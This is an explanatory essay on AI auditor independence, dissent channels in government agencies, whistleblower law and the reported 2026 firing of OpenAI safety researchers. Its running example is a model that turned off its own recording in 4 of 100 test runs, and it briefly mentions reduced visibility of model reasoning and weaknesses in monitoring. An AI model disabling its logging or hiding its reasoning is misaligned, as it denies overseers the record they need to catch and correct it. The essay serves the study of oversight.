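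Pollution is easier to check than most judgments about AI. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a week later and take another reading. A second evaluator could likewise rerun the test in which a model turned off its recording, and repeating such tests at random would take little effort. It would be harder for her to check a colleague's opinion that 4 cases in 100 are nothing to worry about. The nearest equivalent for opinions is to give the same records to another team and compare the two verdicts.

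### An auditing system for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors would see confidential material and verify the companies' claims about safety and security. Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as experience of the work.

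Brundage and colleagues want auditors to depend less on their clients than they do in current practice. They think a fee that doesn't depend on the findings is not enough protection. They also want lead auditors to own no direct stake in the company, and audit firms to keep auditing separate from consulting. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Andersen ended up auditing arrangements it had helped design.

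In other fields, a client often starts to threaten an auditor's independence when it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. If all its clients paid the same, an AI audit firm would need at least ten to stay within 10 per cent, or seven to stay within 15. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and with five clients, each would supply 20 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work.

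A limit on fees would also miss dependence on access, which METR needs from the companies even though its fees would pass at 0 per cent. Regulators could measure the share of an evaluator's projects that need one company's permission. An evaluator that needed it for half its projects would have plenty of reason to keep that company happy, whoever paid the salaries.

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to avoid having companies pay their auditors directly. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could run a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or the industry could pay a levy. The paper recommends none of these because there is so little evidence, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. The autumn agreements brought little progress, since OpenAI pays Apollo directly. Cost shouldn't be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues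 guess that the deepest audits might cost several million dollars a year, which is small compared with what these companies spend on computing.

Their proposal also includes cooling-off periods, meaning a required gap before someone moves between an overseer and the organization overseen, in either direction. Finance has such rules for people who leave to join a client. An American audit firm generally loses its independence if a member of the audit team becomes the client's finance chief within a year. A senior bank examiner who has spent two months or more of her last year on one bank can't take a job there for a year. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would meet that two-month threshold.

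The difficulty is that few people are qualified. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. If Apollo is still about that size, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are around a third of its staff. A strict waiting period for everyone who had recently left an AI company would exclude many of those who best understand how the companies work. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. This seems reasonable, provided the lead auditor knows enough to disagree with them.

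None of these rules applies to the safety researchers whom AI companies employ. Brundage and colleagues describe what happened in aviation when the American regulator let Boeing employees certify aircraft on its behalf. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of those employees perceived undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Rotating them would have replaced one Boeing employee with another under the same managers. An AI company could have a different researcher review each new model, which might catch some old mistakes, but every reviewer would still work for the company and hold much the same stock in it.

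### One company at a time

Rotation also conflicts with the companies' wish to protect their secrets. The ban on simultaneous work that Reuters described would make an evaluator depend on a single company for all of its embedded work, which is the opposite of a 10 or 15 per cent limit.

The evaluator would grow more familiar with the company the longer it stayed. If it moved to a competitor after three years, it would bring three years of the first company's secrets with it. A company worried enough to forbid the evaluator from working for both at once would presumably worry about this too, and would ask for a gap between the two placements.

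Such a gap quickly uses up the supply of evaluators. If four AI companies each want one evaluation organization on site at all times, for three-year terms, four organizations are enough without a gap, because they can all switch companies at the same time. With a one-year gap after every term, each organization is available for three years in four. The companies then need six organizations, since five would leave one company uncovered for part of the time. If every company also wanted a second team to check the first, they would need eleven.

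Moving individuals would be easier. An organization that works with two companies could send a person to one of them for two or three years, bring her back to its own office for a year, and then send her to the other. Many of the technical secrets she learned would be out of date by then. The organization would keep its knowledge of both companies, as an American audit firm does when a partner leaves an account. Each company could also have a second organization read some of the same evidence, in case the whole first organization had grown too friendly with the company. The EU offers roughly this arrangement to companies with joint auditors.

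### The time a new team loses

How often people should rotate depends partly on how long they take to become useful. Three months is a plausible guess for a team that has to learn an AI company's models, tests and internal tools. The next table shows the share of a term that the team would spend learning if it needed three months or six.

| Length of term | Lost if learning takes 3 months | Lost if learning takes 6 months |
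|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 50% |
| 3 years | 8% | 17% |
| 5 years | 5% | 10% |

If learning the job takes three months, extending a team's term from one year to three cuts the share of the term spent learning by 17 percentage points. Extending it from three years to five cuts that share by only about 3 more points, and gives the team two more years to make friends and defend its old decisions. On these assumptions, three years looks better than one or five. The case for five is stronger if learning takes six months.

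Short terms are less wasteful than these figures suggest. The figures count a new team as useless until it has finished learning, but METR and Redwood found real weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. They also include no learning time for the old team, although at an AI company part of what that team knows goes out of date with every new model. Still, if a new team did need three months to learn, it would lose three-quarters of a four-month placement, so Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI may be quite valuable.

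Replacing everybody at once means that for a while nobody on the team knows the company. With six people on three-year terms, the organization could replace two each year. The team would still spend 8 per cent of its working time learning, but four people would always know where the old test results were and which tests tended to break.

Those four could also pass on their assumptions, as experienced colleagues do in standard onboarding. If they tell a newcomer at the start that the 4 runs in 100 came from a clumsy instruction, she no longer sees the case with fresh eyes. They could instead have her judge a few old cases before she sees the verdicts, like the researcher in the twelve-month illustration, and then ask her about any disagreements.

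## Dissent channels in government: the State Department and the nuclear regulator

A newcomer who reads an old case and thinks the engineers were wrong still needs a way to raise that disagreement. One option is a dissent channel, a formal process for disagreeing with a decision, in which the organization must respond and may not retaliate. The US State Department has had one since the Vietnam War. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two, one for pending decisions and one for decisions already made.

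### The Dissent Channel's rules

In November 1970, more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter to the Secretary of State opposing the invasion of Cambodia. Somebody leaked it, and President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire them all. Berndt and Holzer write in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that the signers kept their jobs but came under intense pressure. In February 1971, the department gave its officers the right to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty".

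That right did not require anyone to read the statement. The department issued its first instructions for submitting one in November 1971. The head of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that the instructions did not require the department to act. The Open Forum wanted a named office to pass each dissent to senior officials and answer it. In April 1972 the job went to the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary on long-term strategy.

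According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), any US citizen employed by the State Department or the aid agency USAID could use the channel. The department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) restricts it to substantive questions of foreign policy, so complaints about a manager have to go elsewhere. The Policy Planning Staff normally aims to give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Under the manual, the department can discipline anyone who retaliates against a message's author or reveals the message to unauthorized people.

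Dissenters must rely on the leaders whose policy they criticize to enforce these protections. In April 1971, the US consulate in Dhaka, headed by Archer Blood, used the new right to send a cable protesting American inaction over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The administration kept its policy and recalled Blood to Washington early.

### Syria in 2016 and the travel ban in 2017

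In June 2016, 51 State Department officials sent a memorandum through the dissent channel arguing for limited American air strikes against the Syrian government, which they thought would negotiate seriously only under military pressure. Newspapers soon obtained the memorandum. Secretary of State John Kerry said he respected the process and met about ten of the signers. He had himself pressed President Obama to consider strikes, but the decision was Obama's, and he did not change course.

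An AI company could easily repeat this mistake. If a safety researcher's objection goes to the head of safety but only the chief executive can delay a release, the researcher may get a prompt and friendly answer from someone who has already raised the same objection with the chief executive and been overruled.

The travel ban produced a much larger protest. On 27 January 2017 President Trump barred most citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States for 90 days. A draft dissent memorandum went round embassies by email and gathered about 1,000 signatures. Before the signers had submitted it, the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that they should "either get with the program or they can go". The manual's ban on retaliation covers the State Department's officers, but it could not stop the president's spokesman from telling them to leave. Courts suspended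 the order within days, and the lawsuits forced the administration to replace it in March. There is no sign that the memorandum helped bring about the change.

Neither case shows that the dissenters were right. Strikes on Syria might have shortened the war or brought American pilots into a fight with Russian ones, and the 51 officials could not know which. The two cases are also unusual because they leaked. Berndt and Holzer argue that messages that did not leak have led to policy reviews, changed timetables and influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. They may be right, but the recent examples are classified, and Holzer used to oversee the channel.

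It is unclear how the channel works now. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) marked the sections of its manual on the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum as under review. *Trust is Gone* (2026), published by the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, reports a survey that 1,061 members answered in August and September 2026. Some wrote that reports from abroad had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The union is in open conflict with the administration, and angry members were probably more likely to reply. Still, if diplomats hesitate to put bad news in an ordinary cable, few are likely to send a formal dissent to the Secretary.

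### Objecting before and after a decision at the NRC

The NRC's first procedure, non-concurrence, applies while a document is still a draft. The people who helped write or review the draft each sign it to show agreement. *Fission Stories #194*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC, describes an inspection report that ten inspectors and supervisors had to approve. A reviewer who disagrees and can't settle the matter with her supervisor records her non-concurrence and her reasons on a form. The agency then has to answer her in writing.

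Non-concurrence would have suited the researcher in the twelve-month illustration, who signed a release form with "no objection" although a model had crossed her limit. She could have recorded her disagreement without having to block the release herself.

However, the procedure allowed the manager responsible for a document to sign it before anyone had finished evaluating the objection, if there was a "compelling reason". *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, recommended requiring the manager to consult the office that runs the procedure before signing. If an AI company copied this exception, it would probably invoke it before every launch.

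The second procedure, the differing professional opinion, applies once the agency has adopted a position. Somebody who lost an argument over a draft can raise the same concern again here. The NRC (2023) set out the steps and its target times, in working days:

| Step | What happens | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The employee describes the position, the objection, the safety significance and the likely consequences, and can suggest panel members | None |
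| Screening | A programme manager decides whether the procedure covers the issue | 10 days |
| Rapid resolution | The manager may bring the two sides together to look for a settlement | 10 days |
| Panel | The agency appoints a panel, normally of three, including one person from the employee's list | 10 days |
| Report | The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates and makes recommendations | 75 days |
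| Decision | A senior manager accepts or rejects the opinion and gives reasons | 30 days |
| Appeal | The employee has 15 days to appeal, usually to the NRC's top staff official | 77 days |

Panel members cannot have authority over the employee, and if possible they should not have helped form the disputed position. An employee who wants to stay anonymous can ask a manager to submit the opinion for her. When the case closes, the employee can ask the NRC to publish the file, with her name removed if she likes, but management decides what to release. If she loses, she still has to do any work the decision assigns her.

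The manager who decides the case normally heads the office that issued the disputed document. This manager also helps choose the panel and is not bound by its report. The decision moves to someone outside that office only on appeal. The manager's role is a more serious fault than the makeup of the panel. The Union of Concerned Scientists complains in *NRC's Decision Making* that the employee can never have a sympathetic majority because she can nominate only one of at least three members, but a panel she had mostly chosen would be no more impartial.

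The target times are also too long for urgent concerns. A decision can take up to 135 working days, or 27 weeks, and a case that goes to appeal can take 45 weeks. Directors can act at once if an opinion seems to reveal an immediate danger, but a result like 4 runs in 100 rarely seems to. If a company planned to release a model in nine days, a researcher who objected might not get a decision until about six months after the release.

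The NRC revised its Differing Views Program on 6 March 2026 to cut that time. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency wanted each case to take much less time without weakening safety, as part of a wider effort to license reactors faster. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, had asked for quicker decisions and for ways to settle disagreements without escalating them. Faster decisions could help objectors, because an answer is more useful before the reactor starts, but they could also mean less thorough investigation of the objections that delay a licence.

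### An inspector's objection at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck went through both procedures. He had spent five years as the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. Geologists had found a new earthquake fault close to the plant. Peck argued that the plant should shut down until somebody showed, in the way its licence required, that important equipment could survive the shaking that this and other nearby faults might cause. Nobody had yet done so, he said, though he did not claim that the plant was unsafe.

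In early 2012 he refused to concur with an NRC inspection report. The agency maintained that the plant's engineers had already checked it against a stronger earthquake, and the plant kept running throughout the dispute. In July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion. A panel rejected his argument, and the head of the NRC's reactor office agreed with the panel in May 2014. The Associated Press obtained his opinion that August, while his appeal was pending. The agency's top staff official turned down the appeal in September, and the NRC then published the file.

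The fourteen-month procedure changed nothing at the plant. At the end of it, Peck still worked for the NRC, as an instructor at its training centre, and anyone could read the agency's reasons for disagreeing with him. Whether he was right depends on what the licence meant as well as on geology.

An earlier case moved only a little faster. In October 2008, an employee objected to how the NRC planned to close a long-running safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling. *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (Leeds, 2008), the memo that appointed a panel to review the case, is dated four weeks later. The panel reported in March 2009, the decision followed in late May, and the case was on appeal by July.

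### Few filings, and few figures on results

The State Department holds 404 retired dissent messages. Berndt and Holzer put the average at almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. These figures count messages, not people, so the travel ban memorandum counts once despite its thousand signers. At the NRC, a poster about the procedures charts non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that stops at 25 a year. Harrison notes that the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions annually.

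Low numbers of filings could mean that people settle most disagreements in conversation, or that they are afraid. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *dissent in the foreign service*, a piece of Reagan-era journalism, found that many officers openly said they feared using the channel, and that officers had filed only five messages in the previous year. The official in charge of diplomatic personnel replied that the decline might be a sign of success. Because a low number is consistent with both explanations, Harrison rejected the number of filings as a measure of how well the NRC's procedures work.

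A better measure would be the share of filings that changed a decision, but neither agency seems to have published that figure. The senior NRC managers and staff whom Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep both procedures even if they had never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. That is a decent reason, but it also meant the NRC could keep the procedures without finding out whether they did any good.

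Harrison gathered more than 400 complaints and sorted them by who had made them. People who filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who decided the cases mostly thought the procedures took too many staff hours. Harrison called reconciling these two sets of complaints the project's biggest challenge.

Fear of retaliation was serious enough for the NRC to complete a separate study of it in June 2018. But Harrison's interviews suggest that staff also stay quiet because they believe filing would achieve nothing. Staff who expected a bad experience were less likely to file, and this belief was a main source of that expectation. A ban on retaliation does not address it. An AI company that wanted its researchers to use a dissent channel would do well to show them a few objections that had succeeded.

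### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

If employees are afraid to dissent, a company could assign someone to argue against the group's preferred choice. This devil's advocate risks little because she was asked to disagree.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared real dissenters with devil's advocates in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Students discussed a personal-injury case in groups where one member argued for a minority position. In some groups, that member really held the position. In the others, the experimenters had openly asked her to play devil's advocate, and the students either didn't know her own opinion, knew she agreed with the position, or knew she disagreed with it. Participants who faced the real dissenter came up with more and better ideas than those who faced any of the devil's advocates.

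Nemeth and other colleagues published a companion experiment the same year, *Improving decision making by means of dissent*, and found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further arguments for what they already believed. Listeners apparently discount someone who argues only because it is her job, and hearing the other side may make them think they have been more thorough than they have.

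These were students with nothing at stake, and an assigned critic may still be better than none. *Group approaches for improving strategic decision making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups enjoyed the work more.

Nemeth's results suggest that safety researchers may be less persuasive because finding fault is part of their job. When one of them asks for three more weeks, an engineer can think that safety researchers always ask for more time. The devil's advocate's role also required her to object, and even when she privately agreed with her own arguments, she had less effect than an ordinary group member who disagreed. A safety researcher may be more persuasive if her record shows that she often finds nothing wrong, or if an engineer from the product team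 shares her objection.

### Do channels absorb dissent?

The best-known account of a government accommodating a dissenter without changing course is *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) by James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy at the State Department and the White House. It concerns George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the Johnson administration. When Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, so he felt he had done his duty and they felt they had given the other side a fair hearing, while the war kept growing. Ball sincerely held these views, but because he had been given the role, his colleagues could treat his opinion as part of the routine.

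The Dissent Channel could do the same to a whole department. Its first instructions emphasized keeping dissent in-house, at least at first, which suited leaders who had just suffered an embarrassing leak. An officer who might have resigned or gone to a newspaper instead writes a memorandum and waits two months for a reply, and by then the decision is old. Blood, the Syria signers and Peck all failed to change the policies they objected to.

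Whether it is a loss when a channel absorbs dissent depends on what the dissenters would have done otherwise. The Cambodia letter had no channel to absorb it, and it leaked, put its signers' jobs at risk, and didn't stop the invasion either. If dissenters would otherwise have stayed silent, their cause loses nothing when nobody acts on their memorandum.

Defenders also point to the written record and the requirement that officials respond. An official who has to explain in writing why an objection is wrong may find that he has no good reason to reject it. The NRC requires reasons detailed enough for an independent reader to follow, and keeps the file for 30 years. Suppose the researcher reports the behavior she saw in 4 of 100 runs, and a manager replies that a clumsy instruction caused it. If the next model does the same thing with a better instruction, the company will have the manager's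 named and dated reply on file and can't claim that nobody had thought of the problem.

This reply depends on access to the record. In 2018 the State Department declassified many of its older dissent messages, all now at least 35 years old. Berndt and Holzer call some of them prescient, on matters such as Mobutu's regime in Zaire. But they chose those examples with hindsight, and a fair test would compare every released message with later events. A company's board deciding whether to release an AI system can't wait 35 years, so the record of dissent would have to reach the board, or an outside evaluator, while the decision was still open.

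The objection therefore seems right about channels where dissent goes only to the managers whose decision is in dispute, but it is weaker against a channel whose answers go to somebody who can reopen the case.

### When there is nothing to file

Any dissent channel is useful only if someone disagrees. The NRC already had a procedure for filing differing opinions when its resident inspectors missed the danger at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The inspectors had no differing opinion to file, so strict protection from retaliation would have made no difference.

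The same is true of a safety researcher who has come to see 4 runs in 100 as normal. She will not use the channel, and the company may be reassured by her silence. If filings fell over several years, the models could have become safer or the staff could have stopped noticing problems, and the company could not tell which from its own figures.

Teaching newcomers to use the channel in their first weeks might help a little, since they still notice things their colleagues have stopped seeing. There seems to be no direct evidence for this from either agency. Harrison recommended training in the procedures and in handling conflict, mostly to make cases go more smoothly, but did not test whether new staff who learned the procedures early raised more or better objections.

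The closest experiments come from medicine. In *Teaching residents the two-challenge rule* (2009), Pian-Smith, Simon and colleagues taught trainee anaesthetists to question a doubtful instruction twice and then take the matter further. In simulated operations, the trainees challenged senior doctors more effectively after the lesson than before it. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so practice alone may explain part of the gain. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016), a randomized experiment with practising anaesthetists, found that a workshop made no clear difference. Such habits may be easier to teach early in a career, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this. Both studies measured whether people spoke up about a problem the researchers had planted. They didn't test whether people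 keep noticing problems after a year of working with colleagues who don't notice them.

Requiring every new researcher to file one objection in her first three months would teach her the form and show her that nothing terrible happens, but it would also teach her to think of dissent as an exercise. Her colleagues would know that she had to object to something, and would treat her as Nemeth's students treated the devil's advocate.

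It would be better to use disagreements the researcher already has. She could write down her own verdict on each test before she hears the team's, and the company could ask her to explain in writing whenever she later signs something different. Most of her explanations would be routine and correct, such as a fault in the recording software. Occasionally she would find that she had no explanation, and she could still refuse to concur before the release.

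## Dissent inside AI companies and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Michael Peck kept his job at the nuclear regulator through more than two years of formal objections. Staff at American AI companies have less job security. Most work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. How freely a safety researcher can disagree therefore depends on the agreements she has signed, which laws protect her, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed before her.

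### What OpenAI staff could say in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Even admitting that the promise existed would break it, according to Lider's *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost*, a Croatian account of that month's resignations. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all the equity they had earned. Secrecy agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but it is unusual for a company to threaten equity that an employee already owns. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticize the company.

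In the invented example of what resigning costs, a researcher with unvested stock and no university post lost $1,375,000 by leaving. She also had $800,000 in vested stock. Under OpenAI's old terms, she could have lost that too if she left and then spoke freely, for a total of $2,175,000.

Sam Altman acknowledged the clause and said that OpenAI was changing it. By the end of May, the company had told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and had released most of them from the promise. In July 2024 Anthropic confirmed that some of its departing staff had also promised not to criticize it, and said it would not enforce those promises against anyone who raised safety concerns.

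In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". Kokotajlo said that several current OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). The signers wanted AI companies to accept four principles, which Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, summarizes:

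- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that stop people from criticizing them.
- Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and with regulators.
- Companies should support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who go public after the official channels have failed them.

The signers also wanted the anonymous process to reach an independent organization with relevant expertise. Few people discussed this request at the time. METR fits the description fairly well, and the dispute two years later centred on conversations with METR.

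The fourth principle is the hardest to apply because somebody has to decide when a channel has failed. Peck got a full answer to his objection and still lost. An employee in his position might honestly think the channel had failed, while the employer thought it had worked and the employee was wrong.

### The protections in force by autumn 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most safety researchers but probably not someone like Coxon, who worked on pretraining. The developer of an advanced model may not punish these employees for a disclosure, or use a contract to prevent one, if it meets two conditions:

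- The employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- She tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

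Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and pass the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her disclosure contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

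The researcher whose model turned off its recording in 4 of 100 runs might not meet the first condition. A badly worded instruction may explain the result, and a court could doubt that she had reasonable cause to believe there was a danger to more than 50 people. The anonymous channel requires only a good-faith belief, so she could use that instead. But only a few colleagues know about the 4 runs, and they would easily guess who had reported them. The release is also nine days away, and her first monthly update could arrive three weeks after it.

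An older California law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to their managers. SB 53 adds protection for warnings about dangers that may be legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. A federal law could even weaken California's protections. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would cancel most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. The final text would determine whether SB 53's whistleblower rules survived.

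AI companies have their own policies on raising concerns. OpenAI's, published in October 2024, offers an anonymous hotline, bans retaliation for concerns raised in good faith and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and that no agreement would stop people from raising safety concerns. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the exact terms may have changed.

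Google's general code of conduct, which bans retaliation but is not specific to AI risk, covers Google DeepMind's staff. Many of them work in London, where the law can protect disclosures that California law does not. A British worker who reveals a danger to an outsider, even a journalist, can be protected if she reasonably believes the information is true, is not acting for personal gain, and has already told her employer or has good reason to fear retaliation. A tribunal must also find that it was reasonable to tell an outsider.

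### How the dismissals came about

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni had jointly led a 2025 paper on the "chain of thought", the notes an AI model writes as it works through a problem. They argued that companies should preserve people's ability to read these notes. Wang had co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

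The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account of the preceding months. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid AI designs that reason without writing down their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose roughly two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

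Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the investigation. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Within weeks OpenAI announced an internal investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

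The two sides agree on most of these events but not on the reasons for the dismissals.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | Nobody had approved Signal, but using it was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | He had permission and removed sensitive details | The same |
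| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and none received a written explanation. They and Greenblatt each deny being The Information's source. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote on X that he believed he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

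OpenAI said on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the full statement, carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says its investigation found more than the researchers had described and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

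### What would settle the dispute

The public evidence fits several explanations. One or more of the researchers may have passed on a secret. OpenAI may have used a leak inquiry to remove three persistent critics. Or the researchers may have kept to loose habits from a hectic summer that OpenAI stopped tolerating after the leak. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni lean towards the third explanation, describing dismissal for conduct that "was considered normal last month". On X, however, Balesni called the dismissals pretextual.

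OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence of bad faith, because employers have privacy and legal reasons to say little. It may also have learned from an earlier case that giving specific reasons can make it look worse. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that in April 2024 the company dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for feedback, and that he had also annoyed managers by taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied that those concerns had led to his dismissal. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse.

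The timing doesn't settle the question either. All three had criticized the AI industry in public for weeks without losing their jobs. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. That counts against the idea that public criticism alone was enough to get them fired. But a company that wanted to get rid of its critics would do better to wait until they broke a rule than to dismiss them over a post.

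A comparison with the other employees whom the security team questioned would be much more informative. If some of them also used disappearing messages but criticized the company less and kept their jobs, retaliation would look more likely. Without publishing any secrets, an outside lawyer could read the investigation file and report whether the rules existed in writing beforehand, whether a manager had approved the contacts, and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches alike.

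On 29 October Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats put some of these questions to OpenAI, asking what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed others for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply.

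The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. It has not done so so far, and METR was among the evaluators that signed agreements with the company in November.

### Which conversations the law protects

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an early opinion from Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI. Bullock wrote that California generally protects whistleblowers who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety organization and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

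Applied to a safety researcher in California, these rules give roughly the following results.

| Whom she tells | Does a whistleblower law protect her? |
|---|---|
| The attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act |
| Her manager, or a safety colleague who can investigate | Yes, on the same condition |
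| A board member | Probably, though a court might have to decide whether a single director has authority over her |
| An evaluator the company has approved | No; she depends on the company's permission |
| An outside researcher, in an informal chat | No |

Permission to talk with an outside researcher protects an employee less than it seems to, because it may cover one topic but not another, or Slack but not Signal. Greenblatt was working for an approved evaluator when he discussed the Hugging Face transcripts, but he was also advocating, in a personal capacity, a proposal about how companies should design their models. An employee who moved from the transcripts to the proposal in the same chat could have gone beyond her permission without noticing.

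The researchers had also raised concerns inside OpenAI, so Bullock's comment doesn't settle the whole case. All three warned colleagues about designs that could make models harder to understand or control, and Korbak complained that METR would get too little access. SB 53 can protect internal warnings, but the researchers would first have to show that they had pointed to a specific and substantial danger, and a warning about a possible future design may be too general for that. If a court then found that such a warning had contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

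SB 53 fits another episode better. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Constantin relays this from the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. SB 53 would probably have protected the two employees from punishment, but it didn't oblige anyone to act on their warnings. The lawmakers say that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the warnings.

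California could extend its protection to approved evaluators without letting employees give secrets to anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed a law creating a state registry of AI auditors, as CNBC (2026) reported. The state could protect disclosures to registered auditors who have a duty of confidentiality and no tie to a competitor. This would give employees something close to the independent organization that the "Right to Warn" signers asked for in 2024. Companies would still have reason to worry about leaks, but they would know in advance who might receive their secrets.

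### Secrets and silence

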